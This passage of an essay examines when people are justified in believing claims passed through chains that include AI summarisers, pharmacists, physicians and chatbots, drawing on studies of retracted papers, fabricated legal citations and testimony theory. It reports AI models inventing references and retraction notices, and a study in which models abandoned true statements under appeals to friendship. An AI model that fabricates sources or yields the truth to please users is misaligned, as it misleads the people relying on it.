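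Whether a model mentions a retraction also depends on what it is asked. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, asked three models which study had reached a certain conclusion about stem cells, and the study was always a retracted one. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its 93 answers on retracted articles and mentioned the retraction in about six in ten of those. Grok 3 did so in fewer than half of its 69. DeepSeek used only one retracted article, but it invented references in 82 answers. Thelwall (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, had ChatGPT judge the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise questionable articles, 30 times each. According to the University of Sheffield's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors*, none of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. Summarising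 is closer to this second task, since nobody asks a summariser whether the article is still valid.

These systems are older than the best ones now in use, and newer ones search the web more often. Still, in October 2026, McIntosh and Agrawal asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste, and it recommended a paper as "the most directly relevant" without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in 2017 (*When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, 2026). This single example shows that the problem still occurs, but it can't show how often.

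A defeater can also be a trial that nobody in the chain has found. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) compared chatbots' answers to medical questions with Cochrane reviews, systematic surveys of the evidence. On average, a single answer included 39% of the studies in the corresponding review, and larger studies were more likely to appear. An answer could easily omit a small trial that found harm in patients with kidney disease. Pooling all the answers raised the figure to 74%.

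Gracia's other experiments suggest a remedy. He showed five models 59 pairs of passages from European Union laws, each an original and its official correction, and asked which one applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected text 53% of the time, little better than guessing. When each passage came with its date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time. The label made the task easy, and Gracia co-founded a company that works on such problems. But a clinic should want the task to be easy. If its software attaches the article's current status to the text before the summariser receives it, the summariser doesn't have to recall that status.

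### Doubts that arise on the way

AI links can also create unfounded doubts. In one of Thelwall's tests, a model produced a detailed retraction notice, including charges of plagiarism, for an article that no journal had retracted. A pharmacist who read the notice would have a misleading defeater until they checked the journal's website.

When given titles and abstracts, the models raised only 28 such false alarms in nearly 49,000 answers about articles in good standing, or about 0.06%. On average, they recognised 15% of the retracted articles. If these rates held generally, and journals had retracted one article in a thousand, a model's claim that an article had been retracted would raise the chance of a retraction from 0.1% to about 21%. Thelwall concludes that it seems safe to ignore such a claim, but his figures suggest that it is a good reason to check, even though the details in the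 notice may be worthless.

A model can also give a real defeater too much weight. Suppose the guidance rests on two good trials and a journal retracts one of them. The other trial still supports the drug. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested ten models on simple problems of this form. In one example, the rule is to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has both priority and the highest score, so B is still the right choice after the researchers withdraw B's priority. The models gave the right answer in only 46.7% of such cases, compared with 93.1% when the withdrawal changed the answer. They seem to have rejected conclusions because one supporting reason was gone, even though another remained. Letting them write a short explanation first raised the 46.7% to 74.5%.

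The task was artificial and the models fairly small, so the effect may not be the same size in clinical software. But the result still shows why passing on every doubt is not enough. If a patient hears that the clinic no longer recommends the drug, when one sound trial still supports it, the patient loses a justified belief for a bad reason.

### Is an error rate a reason to doubt every answer?

Suppose the patient learns that one in twenty of the clinic's AI drafts contains a serious error. This can defeat a belief based on a draft if the patient had assumed a lower error rate. The mere possibility of error can't defeat every such belief, or nobody could learn anything from an imperfect source, and the calculations in this example already include the error rate. If the patient had taken a single source to be right 99% of the time, its report would have raised a probability of 10% to 92%.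 If the source turns out to be right 95% of the time, the report should have raised it only to 68%, so the new information is a large but partial undercutting defeater.

A harder problem is what a good error rate can support. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of a thousand has a 99.9% chance of losing, yet many philosophers deny that this person knows, before the draw, that the ticket will lose. But an author may know each claim in a carefully researched book while expecting that the book contains a mistake somewhere. In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock (1994) set out to explain why the two kinds of case differ. One difference is that the author has looked into each claim, while the ticket holder has only the odds. A patient whose only reason to believe a draft is that 95% of drafts are right resembles the ticket holder. If the pharmacist has compared this draft with the article, the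 patient's belief is more like the author's belief in a single claim.

A system's overall rate may also be the wrong one to use for a particular topic. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes scoring AI research systems by the share of their supporting citations that don't point to unmarked retracted papers. It warns that a high overall score is not reassuring, because retracted papers are concentrated in contested and fraud-prone topics. If 99% of a system's citations are sound in general but only 80% are sound for drugs with a history of scandal, a patient taking one of those drugs should go by the 80%.

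AI systems make mistakes, but so do physicians and pharmacists, and nobody thinks this defeats everything they say. Human sources also handle retractions poorly. Gracia found that 53% of a sample of retracted papers had received at least one citation a year or more after the retraction. If error rates were all that mattered, a clinic should prefer whichever source had the lower rate for the question at hand.

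But people often give some sign of when they are likely to be wrong. A physician who is unsure about kidney disease may hesitate or offer to look it up, and the patient can then doubt that answer without doubting the rest. When Gracia asked five models about the corrected laws without showing them any documents, 45% of the answers that committed to one version gave the erroneous one, and only one answer in 295 was some form of "I don't know." The short prompt pushed the models to answer, so other prompts might do better. Without such signs, the patient can only doubt every answer equally.

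Human mistakes also vary more from place to place than an AI system's do. If one pharmacist misses a retraction, another across town may well have seen it and could tell the patient. But if both pharmacists use the same AI summariser, the second is likely to repeat the mistake, and the patient may take their agreement as further evidence that nothing is wrong.

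## What must each link check before passing a claim on?

Either pharmacist could have found the retraction on the journal's website. But a chain of reliance saves work only if each link doesn't have to check everything. A pharmacist with forty drafts to sign can't look up the article behind every sentence, and a physician who tried would have no time for patients. Hardwig's 99 physicists had to take most of one another's work on trust, and a patient who wanted to check the stroke claim fully would have to run another trial.

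A sensible division of the work would have each link check what it can see better than the other links can, and tell the next link what it has left unchecked. A link that checks nothing adds its own mistakes without removing anyone else's. It may also stop later links from checking, if its signature suggests that somebody already has. What that link knows also goes unused. The pharmacist is well placed to notice a wrong dose, and only the physician knows that this patient has kidney disease.

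### Reporting what someone else said

Philosophers usually treat testimony as an exchange between a speaker and a hearer. Claveau and Turbide's *Mediated Testimony, or the Epistemology of Reporting the Words of Others* adds a mediator, such as a journalist or a search engine. In a given context, the mediator reports to the hearer what the speaker conveyed, along with some informational cues. The AI summariser is a mediator when it reports what the trial authors found, and its cues might include the article's date and a link to it.

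Reporting a claim is different from asserting it. "The trial found that the drug lowers the risk of stroke in patients over 65" can be true even if the drug doesn't work, so a summariser that produces this sentence only has to match the article. The physician who says "this drug will lower your risk" is asserting the claim and needs more support, because the drug has to work for this patient. A draft that drops "the trial found that" turns a report into an assertion, and the pharmacist can no longer tell whether anyone has judged the claim to be true.

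Claveau and Turbide identify transparent relevance and measured gatekeeping as two principles that matter in debates over social media. At the clinic, transparent relevance could mean that readers can see why a summary includes some findings and not others. A summariser might select results because they were the trial's main outcomes, or just because they appeared in the abstract, and a pharmacist would want to know which. Measured gatekeeping could mean that a link withholds only what it has reason to withhold. A pharmacist who doubts the 20% figure can mark it as doubtful without deleting the whole recommendation.

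Williams (2026), in *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, warns against making AI the only gatekeeper. Williams distinguishes internal trust, which experts place in one another's findings, from external trust, which everyone else places in them. Unlike experts, other people mostly can't assess data and methods, so they depend on intermediaries such as journalists, who know what a particular audience already believes and worries about. On this view, AI should be one fallible intermediary among many, and the others should be free to challenge it.

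Part of the argument is that designers face a circle when they check an AI system that identifies misinformation. To know that the system has identified it correctly, they must know that its method is reliable, but to know that, they must know that what it identified really is misinformation. Williams doubts that expert consensus can break the circle, partly because experts are most likely to reach lasting agreement on the easier questions.

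The circle is a serious problem for disputed political claims, but a clinic can often avoid it. Anyone with the trial article can compare a draft with it, without first settling whether the drug works. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* limits the circle to people with no independent access to the truth of the claim or the reliability of the method. The case for human intermediaries is weaker than the case against relying on AI alone. Williams admits that bad intermediaries can copy whatever good ones do to win trust, and gives no figures showing that people who challenge one another pass on claims more accurately. Still, a pharmacist and a physician who can each overrule the draft give the patient some protection against a fault in the software.

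### Five local checks or one check against the source

Suppose that each of five links errs 5% of the time. In the two-answer model, the last report is then right with probability 0.795. Now suppose each link checks its own output against what it received and repairs 80% of its errors. Every link's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and the probability that the last report is right rises to:

1/2 + 1/2(0.98)⁵ ≈ 0.952

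Alternatively, nobody checks anything until the end, when someone compares the final claim with the original source and repairs 80% of the errors. Before this check, the claim is wrong with probability 0.205. Afterwards, a fifth of those errors remain, so the claim is right with probability:

1 − 0.2 × 0.205 ≈ 0.959

A single check of the last version against the original does slightly better than five local checks. It can catch a mistake whichever link made it. The local checks also remove four-fifths of the mistakes, but one link at a time. The small difference comes from mistakes that cancel each other out, which are more common when nobody has checked along the way.

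The figure of 0.959 assumes that checking the source would expose any mistake, including one by the trial authors. But if they got the answer wrong, their article contains the same mistake, so comparing the final claim with the article can repair only the mistakes of the four later links.

| Who checks, repairing 80% of the errors within reach | Checks needed | Last report is right |
|---|---|---|
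| Nobody | 0 | 0.795 |
| The four links after the authors, each against what it received | 4 | 0.915 |
| Someone at the end, against the article | 1 | 0.919 |
| All five links, each against what it received | 5 | 0.952 |
| Someone at the end, against a source that exposes every mistake | 1 | 0.959 |
| All five links, and then someone at the end against such a source | 6 | 0.990 |

Checkers also sometimes make right claims wrong, and each extra check gives them another chance to do so. If each check spoils 2% of the right claims it examines, five local checks bring the final figure to only 0.871, while the single check still gives 0.943.

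However, the final checker may find errors harder to spot, because by then the text can look very different from the article. To match five local checks in the original calculation, the single check must find about 77% of the errors. If it finds only 60%, the result is 0.918, and the local checks are clearly better.

### When going back to the source is not enough

A pharmacist who only checks that each sentence of the draft appears in the article will approve a draft that has lost the clause about kidney disease. To notice the gap, the pharmacist must also start from the article and check which of its limits are missing from the draft. This takes longer, because most of an article doesn't belong in clinical guidance and someone has to decide which omissions matter.

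Some of what the links add isn't in the article. If the pharmacist adds a warning about blood thinners from general knowledge, or the physician judges that the drug suits this patient, nobody can check that addition against the trial. Such additions need to be checked where they enter the chain.

Early checks also protect more people when a chain branches. If twenty clinics draft guidance from the same summary, one careful check of the summary can catch an error that each clinic would otherwise have to catch itself. If a pharmacist corrects a draft without telling anyone, the summariser doesn't get fixed and will probably make the same mistake again.

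Sometimes the source is inaccessible, for example because the article is behind a paywall or the authors never published the data. The links can then make only local checks.

### What each link owes the next

A link's main duties follow from the ways a chain can lose justification. A claim's content can change, so a link should keep to what it received or say where it has departed from it. References get lost, so a link should open the cited article and supply a working reference to the relevant passage. The stated confidence and limits of a claim can also change, so a link should keep figures, hedges and conditions in the source's own words. Later links mistake silence for approval, so a link should disclose what it didn't check. Defeaters can turn up after a claim has been passed on, so a link that learns of a correction should send it to everyone who received the claim.

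| Link | What to check | What to pass on with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Trial authors | The analysis against the data | The trial's limits, and any later correction |
| AI summariser | Each sentence against the article, and the article's limits against the summary | The figure, hedges and age limit as the article words them, with the passages they come from |
| AI drafting agent | The recommendation against the article, and whether the journal has corrected or retracted it | The reference, and a list of anything the agent could not open |
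| Pharmacist | Doses, interactions, and the main claims against the article | Which sentences the pharmacist compared with the article |
| Physician | Whether the trial's patients were like this one | The limits that matter to this patient, and any later change in the advice |

If machines can't be responsible for what they produce, the duties in the two AI rows belong to the people who choose and set up the software.

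Disclosing which drafts were checked takes little effort but is easy to neglect. Suppose 20% of the drafts contain an error, comparing them with the article cuts this to 4%, and the pharmacist has time to compare one draft in four. If the pharmacist signs every draft the same way, the physician can only assume an error rate of 16% for all of them. If the pharmacist marks the compared drafts, the physician knows that those have an error rate of 4% and the others 20%, and can examine the others more closely. The marks don't make any draft more accurate, but they let the physician decide how much to trust each one. A standard notice that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't do this, because it appears on every draft.

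When a journal retracts an article, the clinic can only act on the retraction if someone has already recorded which guidance depends on that article and which patients received the advice. A reference therefore lets the pharmacist trace a claim back to the trial and also helps the clinic find everyone who relied on that trial.

### Invented citations in court

Court cases provide the best public record of what happens when links skip these checks. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and a language model can invent a decision with a convincing name and date. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of cases in which a party relied on such material. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (December 2025) put the total at about 712 decisions worldwide, around 90% of them from 2025. By 10 October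 2026 the database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a vendor that follows it.

Many of these cases involve people without a lawyer, but lawyers account for a growing share. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Law360 Canada found 111 Canadian decisions between January 2024 and March 2026 that flagged fictitious citations, including citations to at least 211 non-existent cases. These figures include only what somebody noticed, so part of the rise may come from judges and opponents looking harder.

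As Stanford's Riana Pfefferkorn explains, Charlotin's categories include invented cases, false quotations from real cases or misdescriptions of them, and cases that a later court has overturned. Each needs a different check. A lawyer can catch an invented case by looking up the citation, but has to read a real case to see whether it was misquoted or misdescribed, and search later decisions to see whether it was overturned. A pharmacist would similarly have to check whether the trial article exists, whether it supports the draft, and whether the journal has retracted it.

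UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule that requires people filing documents to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". It also cites 2025 research by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that specialised legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% even though they included a retrieval step. So a lawyer can't skip the check just because the software searched a real database.

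Checking case names isn't always enough either. New Mexico's high court fined a lawyer over a murder appeal in which ChatGPT had invented police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. A lawyer who had looked up every cited decision could still have missed the invention, because testimony has to be checked against the trial record.

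Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief containing invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute, but took responsibility for its errors. The lack of time seems to have spared him a sanction without removing his duty. That seems a fair way to treat a pharmacist with forty drafts as well, provided that somebody also asks who set the schedule.

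Other courts have made lawyers who didn't check their citations pay for the checking that others did. In New York, a federal judge ordered an attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered false citations in his filings (*Law360's Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a case in which the court ordered an attorney to pay more than $55,000 and recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the attorney incompetent to practise.

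These payments point to an incentive to find mistakes that exists in courts but usually not in clinics. An opposing lawyer gains by finding a mistake in a brief, and so has a reason to look for invented citations even when the author was careless. Nobody at the clinic gains by proving the draft wrong. The court example is good support for Williams's idea that intermediaries should challenge one another.

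### Hearsay within hearsay

Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers as proof that it is true. US federal courts exclude hearsay by default, with exceptions for statements that tend to be reliable. When one hearsay statement contains another, Rule 805 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires each to fit an exception. Suppose a nurse writes in a hospital record that a patient reported chest pain. A court can admit the record as a routine business record, and the patient's words as a statement made to get medical treatment. If the nurse had instead written down a visitor's gossip about the patient, the gossip would not fit an exception, even though the record still would.

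This approach rightly stops a good link from making up for a bad one, but it doesn't limit the length of the chain. Ten layers might each fit an exception, yet if each were right 95% of the time, the last report would be right only 67% of the time in the two-answer model. Judges and juries can still give long chains less weight, though no rule specifies how much less.

AI output doesn't fit this scheme well. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output. The remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Typing questions into a chatbot only asks a source about itself. The committee instead compares AI with an expert witness, whose methods a court must find reliable under Rule 702. At present, a party might get around that rule by offering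 the output through a witness who merely "pressed the button".

The committee's proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. If AI output would count as expert testimony coming from a person, the party offering it would have to show that it:

- will help the judge or jury;
- is based on sufficient facts or data;
- is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the case.

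A redraft from May 2026 adds that the party must ordinarily have an expert explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though the court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Some public commenters had suggested unbiased validation tests. For the summariser, a large comparison of its past drafts with the articles they summarised would probably be better proof than an expert's account of how language models work.

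The rule isn't in force, and it may never be. The committee decided in May 2026 to study it further. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that it was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. According to the law firm Proskauer, critics feared that the cost of technical experts would favour rich litigants and that the original wording would cover ordinary evidence such as location data, while the Justice Department thought Rule 702 already dealt with the problem. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* notes that the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed.

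The committee is also considering a draft rule on deepfakes, which are convincing AI fabrications of recordings or other material. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists eight signs of fabrication that the committee's reporter has proposed adding to the explanatory note. By Brinsa's count, at most two concern what a person can see or hear in the item. The others include missing metadata, gaps in the record of who held the file, and independent evidence that contradicts it. Someone who receives a fluent summary should likewise check where it came from and whether independent evidence contradicts it.

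### Relying on a specialist

Auditors often have to rely on specialists, such as an actuary who values a company's pension promises. International Standard on Auditing 620 requires the auditor to evaluate whether the specialist is competent and objective, whether the findings are reasonable and fit the other evidence, whether the important assumptions and methods make sense, and whether important source data are relevant, complete and accurate. The auditor doesn't have to redo the actuary's calculation to do this. For example, an auditor can check the actuary's list of employees against the payroll without knowing any actuarial mathematics.

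The standard leaves the auditor solely responsible for the audit opinion. A report with a clean opinion normally may not mention the specialist, partly because readers might think the auditor was sharing that responsibility. This rule is the opposite of the disclosure recommended above. The rule suits investors, who want one firm to answer for the accounts, but it would suit the physician less well, because the physician still has checks to make and needs to know what to check. The pharmacist can take responsibility for a draft and still say which sentences they compared with the article.

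### A proof of something else

In mathematics, a program can do the hardest part of the check. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. Its kernel, a small core program, tests whether each step follows from the definitions and axioms. If the kernel accepts a proof, a reader hardly needs to worry about a gap in the reasoning, whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

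Lean's kernel tests only the formal statement, and someone has to translate the original question into it. Lean's conventions can mislead a newcomer. For example, if 3 and 5 are natural numbers, Lean gives 3 − 5 as 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. A badly translated theorem may also contain contradictory assumptions, from which any conclusion follows. Before passing on a claim as "verified", a link should read the statement and its definitions, and check that the proof uses no placeholders or unexpected axioms.

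The 2026 proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations show why the statement matters. These equations describe how fluids move, and a well-known prize problem is to determine whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that a flow under a smooth outside force can "blow up", or reach infinite speeds, as Live Science (September 2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*. The prize's official wording allows such a force. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof of blowup with no outside force, which Terence Tao (November 2026) discusses in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*. Their result is stronger because zero force is a special case of a smooth force.

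The sentence "AI has proved that the fluid equations can blow up" fits both results. Someone who read it in October and took it to be about a fluid left to itself would have believed something true that the September proof did not establish. The belief would have been true by luck, as in Gettier's cases. The proof checker worked correctly, but a link in the chain dropped a condition, just as a summariser might drop "patients over 65".

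In the two-answer model, if translating the question into formal language and translating the result back into English each go right 95% of the time, the reader gets the right answer about 90% of the time, even with a perfect proof in between. Improving on this means improving the two translations. Whoever does that has to understand the question but doesn't need to be able to find the proof.

### A checker weaker than the source

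Rules about human review usually assume that the reviewer is at least as good as the system. In *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI (October 2026) compared its diagnostic system with generalist physicians on simulated cases, in which both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

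If such a physician replaced the system's diagnosis with their own whenever the two differed, accuracy on the hard cases would fall from 83% to 36%. If their mistakes were independent, the system would be right in about 90% of the cases where only one of them was. That share would be higher if they tended to get the same cases wrong.

Telling physicians to use their judgement doesn't solve this. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases and let half of the physicians use GPT-4 as well as the usual reference materials. The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Many of the physicians with GPT-4 evidently didn't use the better advice available to them.

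Physicians can also follow advice too readily. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) planted errors in a model's advice on three of six cases. Physicians who received this advice scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for those whose advice had no planted errors, although all of them had been trained to use AI. Both trials used written cases and older models, so the effects may differ in size in a clinic today. But together they suggest that physicians find it hard to tell when the model is right, which this sort of review requires them to do.

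A weaker checker can do more good by first checking the information the system receives, as with the auditor and the actuary, than by checking the diagnosis. In a simulated case, the answers to the system's questions come from a prepared file, but in a clinic they come from a patient who may have forgotten to mention a medicine and from records that may belong to someone else. A physician who is worse than the system at diagnosing hard cases can still notice either problem.

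The physician can also order a test that would come out differently if the diagnosis were wrong, as Tom's doctors did with the antibody test. The clinic can compare the system's past diagnoses with such test results to learn which kinds of case the system gets wrong. A physician then has grounds for overruling it in those cases, even without being the better diagnostician overall.

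## When is the person at the end entitled to believe?

Physicians can find it hard to tell when an AI system is right, and the patient in the drug example has even less to go on. The patient heard one sentence from a physician and has never seen the article, the summary or the draft. Suppose the patient's sister, who is about the same age, asks a chatbot instead of a physician whether the drug lowers the risk of stroke in people like her, reads that it does, and believes it. Whether either of them is entitled to their belief depends partly on how much a hearer must know about a speaker, which philosophers have long disputed.

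### Evidence first or trust first

You ask a stranger where she grew up, and she says "Spokane". You have no particular evidence that she is trustworthy or untrustworthy. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, uses this exchange to introduce the dispute over whether you may believe her. Followers of David Hume think you should suspend belief until you have grounds for thinking her sincere and competent, while followers of Thomas Reid think you may believe her without such grounds.

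Hume's side is called reductionism, because it reduces learning from testimony to perception, memory and inference. You hear what someone says, remember that such reports have usually been true, and infer that this one is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines reductionism as the view that the hearer needs positive reasons to think the testimony is reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. Global reductionists want evidence that people in general tend to say true things. But to confirm what Alice says you may have to ask Bill, and to confirm that Bill is reliable you may have to ask Carly. People are also far more reliable about their own taste in music than about politics, so knowing how reliable testimony is in general would not help much. Elizabeth Fricker defends a local version, in which the hearer needs reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion.

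C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge side with Reid. These non-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is an undefeated reason for doubt. Reid pointed out that children could never be taught anything if they waited for evidence before believing anyone.

Reductionists reply that this permits gullibility, because a reader with no reason to doubt an anonymous blogger would be justified in believing the blog. In an example of Lackey's, you find a notebook dropped by aliens, with a report in what looks like English that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no evidence against the report, but it would be odd to believe it, since you know nothing about how aliens use such sentences.

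Non-reductionists answer that their opponents demand too much. A three-year-old has not lived long enough to check a parent's record. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions to the hotel seems justified in believing the answer, despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger. Some psychological research suggests that people are poor at spotting false testimony, although other researchers dispute this.

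As a compromise, Fricker requires adults to have positive reasons for believing what they are told, but exempts young children. Lackey argues that the hearer needs only enough reason that relying on the speaker is not irrational, but that the speaker must also actually be reliable.

| View | The patient | The sister |
|---|---|---|
| Reductionism | Justified if what the patient knows about physicians counts, though most of it came from testimony | Justified only with evidence about this chatbot's answers on drugs |
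| Non-reductionism | Justified unless there is a reason for doubt | Depends on whether the default right covers chatbots |
| Lackey's hybrid view | Justified if the physician's statement is reliable | Needs some evidence about the chatbot, and a chatbot that is reliable on drugs |

Strict reductionism has trouble justifying even the patient's belief. A patient who takes a drug to prevent a stroke and doesn't have one can't tell whether the drug worked, whereas someone who takes a painkiller finds out within the hour. The patient therefore can't judge from experience how reliable the physician is on this kind of advice. The patient knows that physicians train for years and can lose their licences, but learned that from other people. If reasons learned from others don't count, hardly anyone is justified in believing anything about preventive medicine.

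Lackey's view suits chains of reliance best, because it explains what goes wrong at the clinic whose pharmacist has stopped reading the drafts. The patient there has done what a hearer should, but still isn't entitled to believe the physician's statement, because it isn't reliable.

Reliability alone isn't enough either. Lackey describes Quinn, who is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said, whatever the evidence. Kevin says truthfully that he is moving to Brooklyn, and Quinn believes him, but Lackey denies that Quinn knows it. If the sister would have believed the chatbot whatever it told her, she is in Quinn's position, even if the chatbot is excellent. Some non-reductionists similarly require hearers to stay alert for reasons to doubt.

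### Does Burge's default right cover a chatbot?

Burge's Acceptance Principle is that people are entitled to accept what someone intelligibly presents as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* sets out his argument in three steps: speech and writing indicate thought, thought indicates a rational source, and hearers can rely on rational sources to present the truth.

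The last step looks weak, because lying is often rational. Burge answers that reason has the function of presenting truth regardless of anyone's private interests, so even someone who lies for good reasons goes against part of their own rationality. Hearers may presume that no private interest is involved unless they have a special reason to suspect one. Graham accepts this default right to believe but doubts that the nature of reason can explain it. Something can have a function without performing it reliably. For example, most of the alarms from a rabbit's danger detector may be false. Reason might also have the function of giving a person true beliefs but not of passing them on, since asserting something is an action that people weigh against their other options.

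A chatbot's answer is intelligible because rational people wrote its training text, but their rationality does not make the particular answer likely to be true. If someone shuffled the drug names in a cardiology textbook, the sentences would still make sense and would still owe their form to a rational author, but many would be false.

If Cappelen and Dever are right that chatbots have beliefs and intentions, the chatbot might itself be the rational source. Burge's argument extends beyond people, and Graham remarks that it would apply equally to a Martian or an intelligent blob. But the chatbot would still have to present the truth regardless of its other aims, and training may have given it some, such as pleasing the user. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) describes conversations with eight models in autumn 2025. Every model at first rejected a false statement but eventually gave up its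 position when the researchers set the facts against a supposed friendship or partnership. Newer models may hold out longer, but a source that gives up the truth under this kind of pressure does not fit the last step of Burge's argument well.

Burge's wider theory suggests another way to decide the matter. On this theory, an entitlement comes from a competence that is working normally and is reliable in normal conditions. Graham takes normal conditions to be those that explain how the competence arose. For understanding speech, these include the conditions in which language evolved and those in which a person learned to talk as a child. Until recently, every speaker in those conditions was human. If conditions become abnormal, the hearer keeps the entitlement as long as they have no reason to suspect the change.

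So someone who reads an AI-written article believing a journalist wrote it keeps the entitlement, while the sister, who knows she is using a chatbot, may not. Readers with this mistaken belief are probably common. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI generated all or part of about 9% of US news articles. The less informed reader is better off, odd as that seems, because any defeater leaves the person who learns of it worse off in this way. The verdict might also change with time. Chatbots may be among the normal conditions of a child who learns to talk partly with them, and that child's entitlement would then depend on how reliable those chatbots were.

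### What Burge thought about computers

Burge wrote about machines directly in a 1998 paper, "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds". Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their program checked 1,834 cases in a calculation far too long for anyone to follow by hand. Some philosophers concluded that mathematicians knew the theorem only through a kind of experiment, which depended on evidence that the equipment was reliable. Burge thought instead that mathematicians could rely on the program in the same way they rely on memory. A mathematician who remembers proving a step yesterday can use it today without first testing their memory.

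The comparison is plausible for Appel and Haken because the program did what they would have done, only faster. In principle, they could have said which case it was checking at any moment and how. Nobody can give a similar account of a language model as it produces the sentence "the drug lowers the risk of stroke". The sister is therefore not entitled to treat the answer as an extension of her own reasoning. She needs evidence that the model answers this kind of question correctly, as she would need evidence that an unfamiliar thermometer is accurate.

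In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean's kernel can restore the default entitlement to believe. Even when an AI system found the proof, the checker's steps are as open to inspection as those of Appel and Haken's program. No equivalent checker exists for a claim about strokes.

Burge originally held that beliefs acquired from other people could sometimes be a priori, meaning that their support didn't depend on perception. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, explains that by 2011 Burge had given this up and regarded all such support as partly empirical. He kept the default right. On Graham's account, this right means that hearers don't have to prove that their sources are reliable, but any knowledge they gain still depends on that reliability. So even if the default right did cover chatbots, the sister could not learn from an unreliable one that the drug works.

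### An external kind of justification

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, also concludes that language models offer a limited kind of justification. Hila distinguishes internalist justification, which requires access to the reasons for a belief, from externalist justification, which requires only a reliable process. A student who works through a proof has internalist justification for the theorem, while one who accepts it because the textbook is reliable has externalist justification. Hila argues that language models reliably pass on information whose reasons people have already worked out, but have no access to those reasons.

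Commuters who cross a bridge rely on engineers, and engineers rely on equations they may never have proved. Hila thinks such reliance is unavoidable, and justified when people meet two duties. They should apply the highest standards within their own area of competence and keep evaluating the sources they use outside it. In the drug example, the pharmacist ought to understand the reasons for the recommended dose, while the patient only has to consider whether the clinic is a good source.

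Hila's main worry is that if language models are usually right, professionals will have less reason to work out why an answer is right, and over time fewer of them will be able to. The patient's justification could then weaken even if the software stayed the same, because the pharmacist would no longer notice its mistakes. This is a prediction, and Hila offers no measurements of how fast it might happen.

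The description of language models as transmitters is less accurate now, because in 2026 AI systems found proofs that no person had worked out in advance. Hila could reply that these proofs became human knowledge in the full sense only when mathematicians understood them. But a proof contains its reasons, whoever wrote it, and a reader who follows them gains internalist justification. A trial summary can provide similar justification if it includes the numbers. The sister has only externalist justification because the chatbot gave her a conclusion without the evidence for it.

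### Conditions for warranted reliance

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, ask what a system must provide, besides accuracy, for a professional or other user to be justified in relying on a particular output. They propose three conditions:

- epistemic humility: the system shows the limits of its competence in a way that users can act on, and keeps doing so when they question it;
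- epistemic access: users can inspect the basis of an output, question it and contest it;
- resistance to epistemic injustice: the system does not discount people's knowledge, or their need for guidance, because of who they are.

They consider all three necessary, and hold that doing well on one cannot make up for failing another.

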